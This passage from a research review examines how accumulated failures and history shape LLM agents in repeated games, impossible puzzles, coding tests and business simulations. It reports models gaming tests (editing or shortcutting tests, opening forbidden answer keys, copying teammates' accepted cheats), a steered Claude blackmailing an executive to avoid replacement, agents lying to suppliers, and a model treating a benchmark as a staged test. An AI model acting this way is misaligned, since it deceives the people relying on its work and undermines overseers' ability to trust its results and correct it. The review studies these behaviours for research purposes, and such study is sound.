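| Model | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 10.6 |
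| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 28.5 |

Length alone can't explain why cooperation collapsed with the real record and recovered with the invented one, because both had the same number of rounds. All five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with only a two-round history, so the invented rounds did more than remove the bad history. The models may have reasonably inferred that a partner who had cooperated 78 times was worth cooperating with. But the invented rounds also showed the models themselves cooperating 78 times, and they could have simply copied that behavior. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

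One variation of the experiment, run in the Traveler's Dilemma, mixed invented rounds of full cooperation and of the lowest claims in roughly the proportions of real play. When the history ended with two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after purely cooperative invented rounds and 3.1% after the mixture. Mistral cooperated 52.4% and 28.8% of the time, respectively. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated almost all the time in both cases.

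In another test, players in the same game had different amounts of memory. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent that could see 2 rounds of history played Public Goods with two that could see 80, it cooperated 37.7% of the time and they cooperated 5.0% of the time. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral, 5 for Gemma and at most 1 for the two Llama models. The players in each game had been through the same events, so the gaps for GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral and Gemma must come from how much of that history each agent could see.

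### What the written reasoning shows

Liu and colleagues say that cooperation broke down because the models looked ahead less, not because they became more paranoid. Yet one of their figures shows a "Paranoia Ratio" that rises as the history gets longer. This ratio is the number of fearful words, such as "betray" and "risk", divided by the total number of fearful and cooperative words, so it can rise either because fearful words become more common or because cooperative words become less common.

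The underlying counts support the researchers' claim. Per 1,000 words, GPT-OSS-20B used 14.4 fearful words with 2 visible rounds and 12.9 with 80, while its cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3. Across the five models counted, the change in fearful words ranged from −11% to +7%, while cooperative words fell by 7% to 57%. "Paranoia" is therefore a poor name for what the ratio measured. The counts don't show what caused the breakdown, though, because players who have stopped cooperating have less cooperation to write about. With 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B once copied the last line of the record instead of reasoning, then defected again.

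To test whether looking ahead protects cooperation, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With 80 past rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game. Cooperation also rose in the three games the model had not trained on, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

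The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not the move that followed, but 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught Mistral to cooperate regardless of past moves. It can't have taught Mistral only to pick a particular label, because the cooperative option had a different label in the Traveler's Dilemma. A model that had learned to look ahead would still punish a persistent defector, unlike one that had learned only to cooperate. The tuned model played copies of itself, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two it had learned.

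Written reasoning often reduced cooperation, although it had protected Qwen3 models from their own past errors in the running-sum task. In the Trust Game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when the prompt asked for a move without any explanation, the largest difference in the study. Across all 28 combinations at that length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4.

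Some of this improvement may come from models ignoring the record rather than reading it more generously. Without reasoning, Gemma cooperated about 100% of the time in the Traveler's Dilemma and 0% in Public Goods at every history length except three rounds. With reasoning and 80 visible rounds, it cooperated in 53% of Public Goods moves. The two GPT-OSS models still cooperated much less with longer histories in most games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 96.8% with 2 visible rounds to 25.3% with 80. But both are reasoning models, so asking them to output only a move may not have stopped them from reasoning first.

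In a game, unlike in the running sum, the record is the only evidence about the other player. Reasoning therefore increases the record's influence, including when it contains mostly defections.

### Rigid within a run and erratic between runs

According to Liu and colleagues, long histories make play rigid within a run but unstable between runs. In the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points over three runs. These figures would be consistent with one run of almost complete cooperation and two of almost none. In that case, a single run would not show how much the agent's behaviour varied.

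The same agent can therefore be both rigid and erratic, in the senses defined at the start, and one process can produce both. If players strongly tend to continue any pattern they begin, a chance difference in the first few rounds can determine how they play the other 490. Early luck seems to have had the same effect when models searched two equally good planets for gold. The average of 34.2% probably describes none of the three runs, so a study has to report behaviour within runs separately from differences between them.

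The spread between runs grew with history length in some cases but not all. It rose from 0.2 to 24.0 points for Llama-4-Scout in Public Goods as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, but stayed below 4 points for Mistral in all four games. For Qwen2.5-Coder in the Traveler's Dilemma, it was 0.6 points with 2 visible rounds, 36.9 with 5 and 0.5 with 80. A likely reason is that nearly every run settles on cooperation at one extreme of history length and on defection at the other, while the outcome at lengths in between depends on chance. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well.

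Continued mutual defection isn't clear evidence that an agent is rigid, because the record suggests that its partner will defect again. With 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game, Gemma noted that the other player always defected and decided to keep defecting too. Its observation was accurate, and defecting was the best reply if only the next round mattered.

The mistake is to look only at the next round. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 200 points, mutual defection earned 100, and cooperating alone earned nothing. Offering to cooperate with a player who defects therefore gives up 100 points. If the offer restores cooperation, it gains 100 points in each later round, of which there would be 99 on average. The offer is worth making if it has more than about a 1% chance of working. An agent that started from a uniform prior would need to see 98 such offers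 fail before its estimate of that chance fell to 1%.

GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning in Public Goods shows how offers to cooperate can stop. With 20 past rounds visible, its plan was to defect until both opponents cooperated in the same round, and only then to cooperate. This rule is prudent for one player, but if all three players are copies of the same model and follow it, each waits for the others to cooperate first.

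Estimating whether each defection was deliberate doesn't fully solve this problem. Mahadew and Shock simulated agents, without language models, that made this estimate. When 5% of moves were accidental, two such agents cooperated more than agents that treated every defection as deliberate. When the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, their cooperation collapsed to 25%, because each agent's suspicion led it to defect, which confirmed the other's suspicion. Cooperation did not collapse when an agent played against a tit-for-tat program, whose rule never changed.

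Retaliation is therefore reasonable when an opponent keeps defecting, or when punishment is likely to make it stop. It becomes an overreaction when it continues after the opponent has returned to cooperation, or when the agent never tests whether the opponent would cooperate again. By this standard, the long-memory agents overreacted more clearly against a short-memory partner that was still offering to cooperate than when all the agents were defecting.

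### Changing course after clear failures

An agent can also fail to change its strategy when an opponent is exploiting it. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer learns to predict the choice. DeepSeek's chat model changed its choice in 0.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.4%. Both shirked almost every time and earned much less than human players. GPT-5 changed its choice in 53.1% of rounds and did about as well as people.

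The two rigid models improved when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's move first and the choice was based on that prediction. GPT-4.1 then matched the human players. DeepSeek's payoffs also rose, even though its predictions were no better than chance. Some of the benefit probably came from varying the choices, because making the same choice every time had made the model easy to anticipate.

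Newer models respond quickly to an obvious failure. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents play four rounds in which they talked and then each claimed part of a shared stock of resources. If the two claims added up to more than the stock, both agents got nothing. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. When the task stayed the same across rounds, the win-stay rate was 51.5% and the lose-shift rate was 84.3%.

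These two rates are hard to compare because the categories overlap. A "win" was any round in which the claims fitted the stock, and a "loss" was any round that fell short of the best possible joint result, so a round with a mediocre result counted as both. The figures for specific outcomes are clearer. The agents repeated the same claims only 0.6% of the time after a round in which both got nothing, but 29.2% of the time after a mediocre result that they could have improved.

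The agents in Yao and colleagues' study were much more likely to get stuck on a partial success than on an outright failure. Pairs that kept their shared history repeated a mediocre result 40.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% when one agent's context was wiped after each round. Showing both agents each other's goals from the start didn't help, and for one pair of models it doubled the rate of repeating mediocre results, from 23.1% to 46.7%. The agents settled on a plan early and often didn't discuss it again as long as it earned something.

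## Expressed distress and cheating after repeated failure

In the resource-sharing game, agents could recover from a failed round by claiming less. Other tasks have no honest solution, so an agent keeps failing until it cheats or admits that it can't do the task. As the failures continue, some models write increasingly distressed replies and some become more likely to cheat, but distress and cheating don't always occur together.

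### Words, internal patterns and actions

After a coding agent fails the same test six times, its language, internal representations and behavior may each change. It may write that it is hopeless and wants to give up. Its activations may represent an emotion concept through a pattern that also appears when the model reads about desperate people. Or it may edit the test so that its code passes.

Expressed distress, an internal representation of desperation, and cheating can each occur without the others. A model can write "I am so frustrated" because such phrases often follow failure in its training text, without then changing its behavior. It can represent desperation because it is reading a desperate customer's email, and it can cheat while writing calm, methodical prose. None of the studies described here determines whether a model feels anything.

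### Distressed replies after repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured distressed language in nine models. In one puzzle, the model had to reach 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step. The researchers told the model that at least one solution existed, although the puzzle was impossible, and rejected every answer it gave. They did the same in conversations that began with ordinary requests or simple questions, such as the capital of France, so some of the answers they rejected were correct.

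Claude Sonnet 4 judged each response by picking out its most negative phrase and rating it from 0 to 10. Mild expressions such as "i am confused" scored 1 or 2, strong negative emotion scored 5 or 6, and extreme outbursts scored 9 or 10. Making many attempts didn't count as distress. When GPT-5 mini rescored 260 responses, 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

Averaged over all conditions, 35% of responses from Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, scored 5 or higher. In the longest conversations, which had seven rejections, its mean score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of these conversations showed strong distress, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The Gemini models also criticised themselves harshly but stayed coherent, while Gemma sometimes broke down into repeated symbols and pleas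 to stop.

Gemma seems to have acquired much of this tendency in post-training, the stage that turns a base model trained only to predict text into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues cut off Gemma's distressed responses after 20 tokens, while the text was still neutral, and had several models continue them. Post-trained Gemma introduced strong distress in 6% of its continuations and base Gemma in 2%. The post-trained versions of two other open models, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3.1, never did. The three base models behaved similarly, so post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

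### Rejection by a user and failure in an environment

A coding agent usually learns that it has failed from a test report rather than a dissatisfied person, and it is unclear whether the two have the same effect. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with neutral replies such as "Okay" and "Continue", Gemma's mean score on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7. They concluded that the distress is caused by negative feedback rather than by being stuck.

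But the neutral replies left out both the disapproval and the information that the answer was wrong. None of the conditions included a failed test, which would give an agent the information without the disapproval. The closest is an earlier version of the experiment in which the only feedback was the word "Incorrect." Gemma's mean score still reached 4.1 by the fifth turn, so a bare notice of failure may be enough to produce expressed distress. But the word still came from the user, and this version had a different judge and included some solvable puzzles. Comparing the same word sent as a user's reply and as a program's output would help show whether the source matters. Agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, have also had breakdowns without a user rejecting their answers.

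Gemma's own earlier replies added to its expressed distress. When the researchers kept the rejections but replaced each earlier reply with a note that it had been omitted, about 14% of responses to the puzzles showed strong distress by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the replies were visible. Models' tendency to copy their own text could explain this difference. But replacing the replies also removed the failed calculations, so the difference may not have come from removing the emotional wording.

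### Training Gemma to stay calm

Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated the distress by training Gemma on only 280 pairs of responses. Each pair contained a calm and a frustrated response from Gemma to the same impossible puzzle. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred response in each pair, here the calm one, more likely. The share of responses with strong distress fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to ordinary requests, and scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests didn't fall. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm responses, without frustrated ones for comparison, did not reduce the distress. One version of this training made its answers much longer and slightly more distressed.

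Two findings suggest that the training changed Gemma's internal patterns and didn't just teach it to hide its distress. Training a few layers near the middle worked almost as well as training all of them, while training only the last 20 layers, where the model selects its words, had little effect. Internal signals of anger and sadness also fell, even when the trained model processed the original model's distressed replies.

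The trained model was still poor at recovering from distress that had already begun. When it continued a highly distressed response, 38% of its continuations showed strong distress. Soligo and colleagues didn't test whether the calmer model was less likely to cheat.

### Finding a "desperate" direction in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each emotion. They then recorded the model's activations on these stories and calculated a vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion. For desperation it was

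v = m(desperate) − m(all)

Here m(desperate) is the average activation on stories about desperate characters, and m(all) is the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. The researchers also removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in activation space, and the position of the model's activations along it indicates how strongly the model is representing desperation.

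These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken painkillers, the "afraid" signal rose with the claimed dose, although only a number in the prompt had changed. However, the signals mainly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, including other people's emotions, rather than a lasting mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues then measured the "desperate" signal during programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a task in which Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that the test lists shared a mathematical property, which allowed a shortcut that would give wrong answers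 on other lists. The signal was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered the shortcut, and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

### Why steering is stronger evidence than a rising signal

The rise in the "desperate" pattern doesn't show that the pattern led Claude to cheat. After several failures, Claude also had a longer context, fewer untried ideas and better evidence that no honest solution existed. Any of these could have made cheating more likely, even if the pattern had no effect. Planning to cheat could even have caused the spike, because desperate characters in stories often break rules.

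The researchers separated these possibilities by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it works:

h becomes h + αv

Here h is the model's activation and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the emotion. The researchers set α themselves, so if the cheating rate on the same tasks changes with α, the added vector must be the cause.

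Steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more, and steering it towards "calm" made it cheat less. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an increase in cheating from 5% to 70% with steering towards desperation. The effect wasn't limited to programming. The paper also cites a rise from 22% to 72% in how often an early version of the model blackmailed an executive at a fictional company to avoid being replaced.

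Steering shows that the "desperate" pattern can cause cheating, but not that repeated failures cause cheating by strengthening the pattern. Steering may also change the activations more than real failures do. To test whether failures act through the pattern, researchers would have to let the model fail repeatedly while holding the pattern at its starting level, then see whether cheating still increased.

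Claude's wording did not reliably reflect its behaviour. When the researchers reduced the "calm" pattern, Claude cheated more, and its text included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating by about as much, but Claude's reasoning sometimes read as composed, so someone monitoring the text for signs of distress would have missed these cases.

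A strong "desperate" signal doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a case in which the signal rose because Claude had used much of its computing budget, and Claude responded by working more efficiently. It is uncertain how far the steering results extend to other models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined how emotion vectors are arranged in an open model but left steering for future work.

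### Cheating after rejection, without steering

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether rejection alone makes a model misbehave. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then an opportunity to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, misbehaving meant opening a forbidden answer key, claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, agreeing with a false statement or quitting. Gemma misbehaved 65% of the time after the rejections and 49% of the time after the neutral replies. The number of turns can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both histories.

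Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. This may have little to do with desperation, since a model told seven times that its answers are wrong has more use for the key than one told "okay". In one reply, Gemma wrote "I have exhausted all logical approaches" before opening the key.

The internal signals are some evidence that desperation plays a role. Among histories with the same number of rejections, a stronger "desperate" signal just before the opportunity to misbehave was associated with more misbehaviour. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The frustration Gemma expressed in words had no such predictive value. However, steering Gemma towards desperation reduced misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering it in a random direction.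 The steering was weak, so this is only slight evidence against desperation causing misbehaviour, but the result from Claude remains unconfirmed in Gemma.

Jhaveri and colleagues trained five versions of Gemma in ways meant to reduce its frustration, then had each continue the same conversations. All five misbehaved less than the original after seven rejections, but in most of them misbehaviour fell by a similar amount after neutral replies. Only two clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection, and both had become worse at correcting calculation errors.

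Observations of agents at work also leave it unclear whether earlier failures cause cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have done so. Hard tasks produce more failures, but they also leave fewer honest ways to succeed, so an agent might cheat on one even if its context contained no record of failure.

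### When a teammate's cheat succeeds

A shortcut that works may influence later choices more than a series of failures does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to change the tests or tailor code to the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

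Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, even though they could run the tests and see their correct code fail. A failed test was therefore rarely enough to make this model cheat. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted in this record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

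The effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that showed it an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

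Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred further cheating. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line added to the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

### The outcome or the example

An accepted cheat gives other agents both a working method and a sign that they can get away with using it. Vaid varied these separately. The table combines results from three of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. The "rule" is a statement that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and the "label" marks the teammate's cheat as accepted.

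| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, no rule | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No cheat, rule | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat, no rule or label | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Cheat and label, no rule | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat and rule, no label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat, rule and label | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Much of the increase in cheating came from the example itself, since an unlabelled cheat raised the rate from 6% to 64%. But the rule alone raised it to 44%, so agents also responded to what the system would accept. The label's effect looks small in percentage points partly because the rate was already high without it. With the rule present, adding the label raised the ratio of cheating to honest agents from about 7:1 to 27:1.

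The recorded outcome of the cheat mattered more when an honest teammate objected. In Vaid's experiment, the teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% cheated when the record labelled it as accepted.

Other agents' failures had a smaller effect. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The record contained no cheating to copy, so the failures must have caused the increase, perhaps by leading agents to expect that honest code would not pass.

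An agent's own record can influence it almost as much as a teammate's. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. The effect could also carry over to a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. On that problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate after an accepted cheat was 39%, so most of the effect depended on having the full conversation in context.

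Cheating also spread, without any labels, through networks of 256 agents that could each see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In the networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The absence of accepted labels may explain why the cheating didn't carry over, though the networks also differed from the single conversations in other ways.

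## What records of long tasks show

Most of the experiments described so far changed one feature of a short, artificial task. Agents doing longer work use many tools, learn the results of some actions only days later, and can choose among many strategies. Researchers study this work by reading traces, the full records of an agent's actions, observations and reasoning. Traces contain behaviour that nobody designed an experiment to find, such as an agent reporting its own daily running costs to the FBI. But a trace can't show what the agent would have done if an earlier step had gone differently.

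### A vending machine in 2025

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to find wholesalers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. None of these jobs is hard, but a run could last 2,000 messages, and the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up.

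Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final net worth averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476. The model and the task were the same each time, so the difference came from chance in the simulation and in the model's output.

That worst run lasted about 18 simulated days. Sonnet ordered products and believed they had arrived before they had. When it told a helper agent to stock the machine, the helper reported errors. Sonnet could have solved the problem by checking again later, but it also mistakenly thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. A run ended early only if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Sonnet searched for a support team that didn't exist, warned imaginary executives of a collapse, and then declared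 the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, Sonnet took this for theft and reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Whenever the program told it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead.

Most of what Sonnet did followed from false beliefs it formed in the first days, although it seemed to become more erratic with each failure. If the business really had closed, objecting to the fee would have been reasonable. Sonnet may also have been copying the alarmed tone of its own earlier emails, as Gemma seemed to do after repeated rejections.

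Other models made the same mistake about deliveries, with different results. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. This looks like copying from its own earlier messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that an email about its delivery was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It then restocked and made some sales. Correcting the mistake about the delivery was enough to end the breakdown, even with a long record of failure in its context.

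Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the breakdowns came from a full context window. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the agent's 30,000-token window filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 and whose window filled on day 111. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that a full window causes collapse, because a model that does little each day will tend to reach both points later.

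The timing is better evidence. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its context window had filled, and its visible history had not grown during those days. Length may still have done some harm, since GPT-4o mini performed worse when it could see more of its history.

### Business simulations in 2026

The best current models no longer break down like this. *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run covers a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the top models used their tools at a steady rate all year. In the 2025 study, every model, on average, stopped making sales before the run ended.

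The failures the company now describes mostly involve dishonesty rather than incoherence. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers, for example by inventing cheaper offers from competitors. GPT-6 Sol still had an average final balance of $14,428, second only to GPT-6 Astra. Other recent models have done badly, including Grok 4.3, which averaged $35. However, a final balance doesn't show whether an agent broke down or just ran the business poorly.

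Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a simulated year of running a vending machine, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. But an agent may respond differently to setbacks it thinks are staged, which makes the results harder to apply to real businesses.

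In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online shop for a simulated year five times, and four of them went bankrupt in some runs. Two runs with GPT-5.5 ended as early as day 17, before the shop had received any revenue. The agent had hardly had time to react to a long series of losses, which suggests that it spent too much at the start.

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, found a less obvious kind of decline when they had eight models run an online shop for 365 simulated days, three times in each of two harnesses. Refunds, fines and bad reviews arrived long after the decisions that led to them. The best combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, ended with 27.3% of the average net assets of three people who had never run an online shop. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple program with fixed rules.

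Many of the agents gradually did less. With Hermes, the share of decision periods in which Qwen3.7-Max took any action in the shop fell from 62% to 37% over the year. The study's clearest case of an agent giving up after poor results was a run in which Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 periods, although it still had useful options.

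Inactivity doesn't explain the whole gap between agents and people. In the simpler of the two harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol made 7,257 tool calls, almost as many as the human average of 8,311, but ended with 19% of the assets the human players had.

Other agents acted for months on a mistaken belief. Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, but demand for each product was independent of the others. It cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max thought the year ended on day 285 and stopped adding products on day 282. It corrected the error only when the simulation continued past day 285. Both agents were rigid, but neither case shows that failure caused their rigidity.

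### Why falling entropy is ambiguous

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, use the term in-context locking for agents that get stuck on their first patterns or assumptions and then explore only a narrow range of familiar actions. They tested five models on tasks where the models had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one task, the agent moved around a grid and had to work out how each of five letters changed its score or energy. The models did much worse than people.

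As evidence of locking, the researchers measured the entropy of the output of GLM-4.5, an open model. Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of a possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.24 bits. GLM-4.5's median entropy fell during its runs in all three tasks and rose slightly near the end, when the model wrote its conclusions.

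Luo and colleagues say that this drop in entropy confirms in-context locking, but learning also lowers entropy. If an agent considers four rules for the letter A equally likely and its experiments rule out three, its statements about the letter should become more predictable. An agent that settles on a wrong rule after one lucky result becomes just as predictable. Much of an agent's output is also tool names and standard formatting, which get easier to predict with repetition, whatever the agent believes about the rules.

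To distinguish learning from rigidity, researchers could check whether the agent's hypotheses become more accurate as entropy falls. They could also check how the agent responds when an experiment contradicts its current hypothesis. A learning agent should become less certain, while a rigid one should carry on as before.

Luo and colleagues also argue that the task's length was a bigger obstacle than its difficulty. GLM-4.5's score on the grid, which is the share of hidden rules it identified, fell from 34.4% with one rule to 5.6% with five. But multiplying the score by the number of rules shows that the model found almost the same number per run, an average of 0.34 when there was one rule and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. Its score therefore fell mainly because there were more rules to find.

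### Successful and failed runs of the same task

Researchers can learn more from traces by comparing runs in which the same model succeeded and failed at the same task. Lee (2026) did this in *Capable but Unreliable*, using public traces from Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that involve software such as email, calendars and online shops. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. All three runs failed in 65% of the model-task pairs and succeeded in 12.5%. The other 515 pairs had mixed results. Within such a pair, neither the model's ability nor the task's overall difficulty can explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

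For each task, Lee defined a canonical path, which is the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid comparing a model with itself, this set excluded runs by models from the same family. A run's adherence to the path is

A = (tools in both the run and the path) / (tools in either)

Suppose the path contains four tools, and a run uses three of them plus one other. The run and the path share three of the five tools that appear in either, so A is 0.6. On average, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference was statistically clear but modest, and successful runs scored higher in 59.8% of the pairs.

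Lee concludes that failed runs gradually drift off the path, with each departure making another more likely. One piece of evidence is that, in an analysis of partial runs, the gap in adherence grew from close to zero a tenth of the way through to 0.012 at the halfway point, 0.015 at three-quarters and 0.039 at the end. Departures also came in clusters. After a call to a tool outside the path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%.

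Neither result rules out a single early mistake. The measure records only which tools an agent used, so it can't detect an agent that opens the wrong file with the right tool. The damage may become visible only later, when the agent starts searching for information that was in the right file. Successful runs also reach the final stages of a task, so the tools for those stages are on the path. A failed run that never gets that far will score lower at the end, even if it left the path because it was failing.

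Calls outside the path may also cluster because one activity can take several calls. If an agent checks a calendar that most successful runs didn't need, it may make four calendar calls in a row. All four lie outside the path, but the first didn't necessarily make the agent's judgement worse. Using an unusual tool isn't necessarily an error either, so this clustering differs from the self-conditioning in the running-sum task, where each answer was right or wrong.

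After an error, agents in the study tried the same tool again about 47% of the time, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. This suggests that stubborn repetition isn't what separates failed runs from successful ones. However, the figure doesn't distinguish identical calls from corrected ones, so it could include both stubborn repetition and sensible repairs.

### Recovery after failed edits

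Coding traces allow a simpler measurement of how often an agent recovers after a failed edit. The 2024 SWE-agent paper reported this for an early coding agent running GPT-4 Turbo. The agent's harness rejected edits that contained certain basic errors, such as faulty syntax. An attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance was 57.2% after one rejection and fell further as rejections accumulated.

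Differences in difficulty alone could produce this decline, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks. Suppose four in five edits are easy, with a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 40% chance.

| Attempt | Share of remaining edits that are hard | Chance that this attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second, after one failure | 60% | 60% |
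| Third, after two failures | 90% | 45% |

The success rate drops from 80% to 45% because the easy edits succeed early and the hard ones remain. An agent that sees two failures should therefore lower its estimate of the next attempt's chance of success, but it shouldn't conclude that reading about those failures has made it worse at editing.

The SWE-agent figures also come from an old model and cover edits that the harness rejected immediately, not repairs that failed their tests. Comparable newer figures are scarce. In Yang's more recent model (2026), the error rate is much higher when a failed attempt is left in the context, but this could also reflect differences in difficulty.

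### Does failure cause failure?

Suppose a researcher collects a hundred failed runs and finds that failed actions are most common near the end. The argument that failure causes failure then goes as follows:

1. In failed runs, later steps fail more often than earlier ones.
2. The agent could see its earlier failures when it took the later steps.
3. Nothing else made the later steps of these runs more likely to fail.
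4. Therefore, seeing the earlier failures caused some of the later ones.

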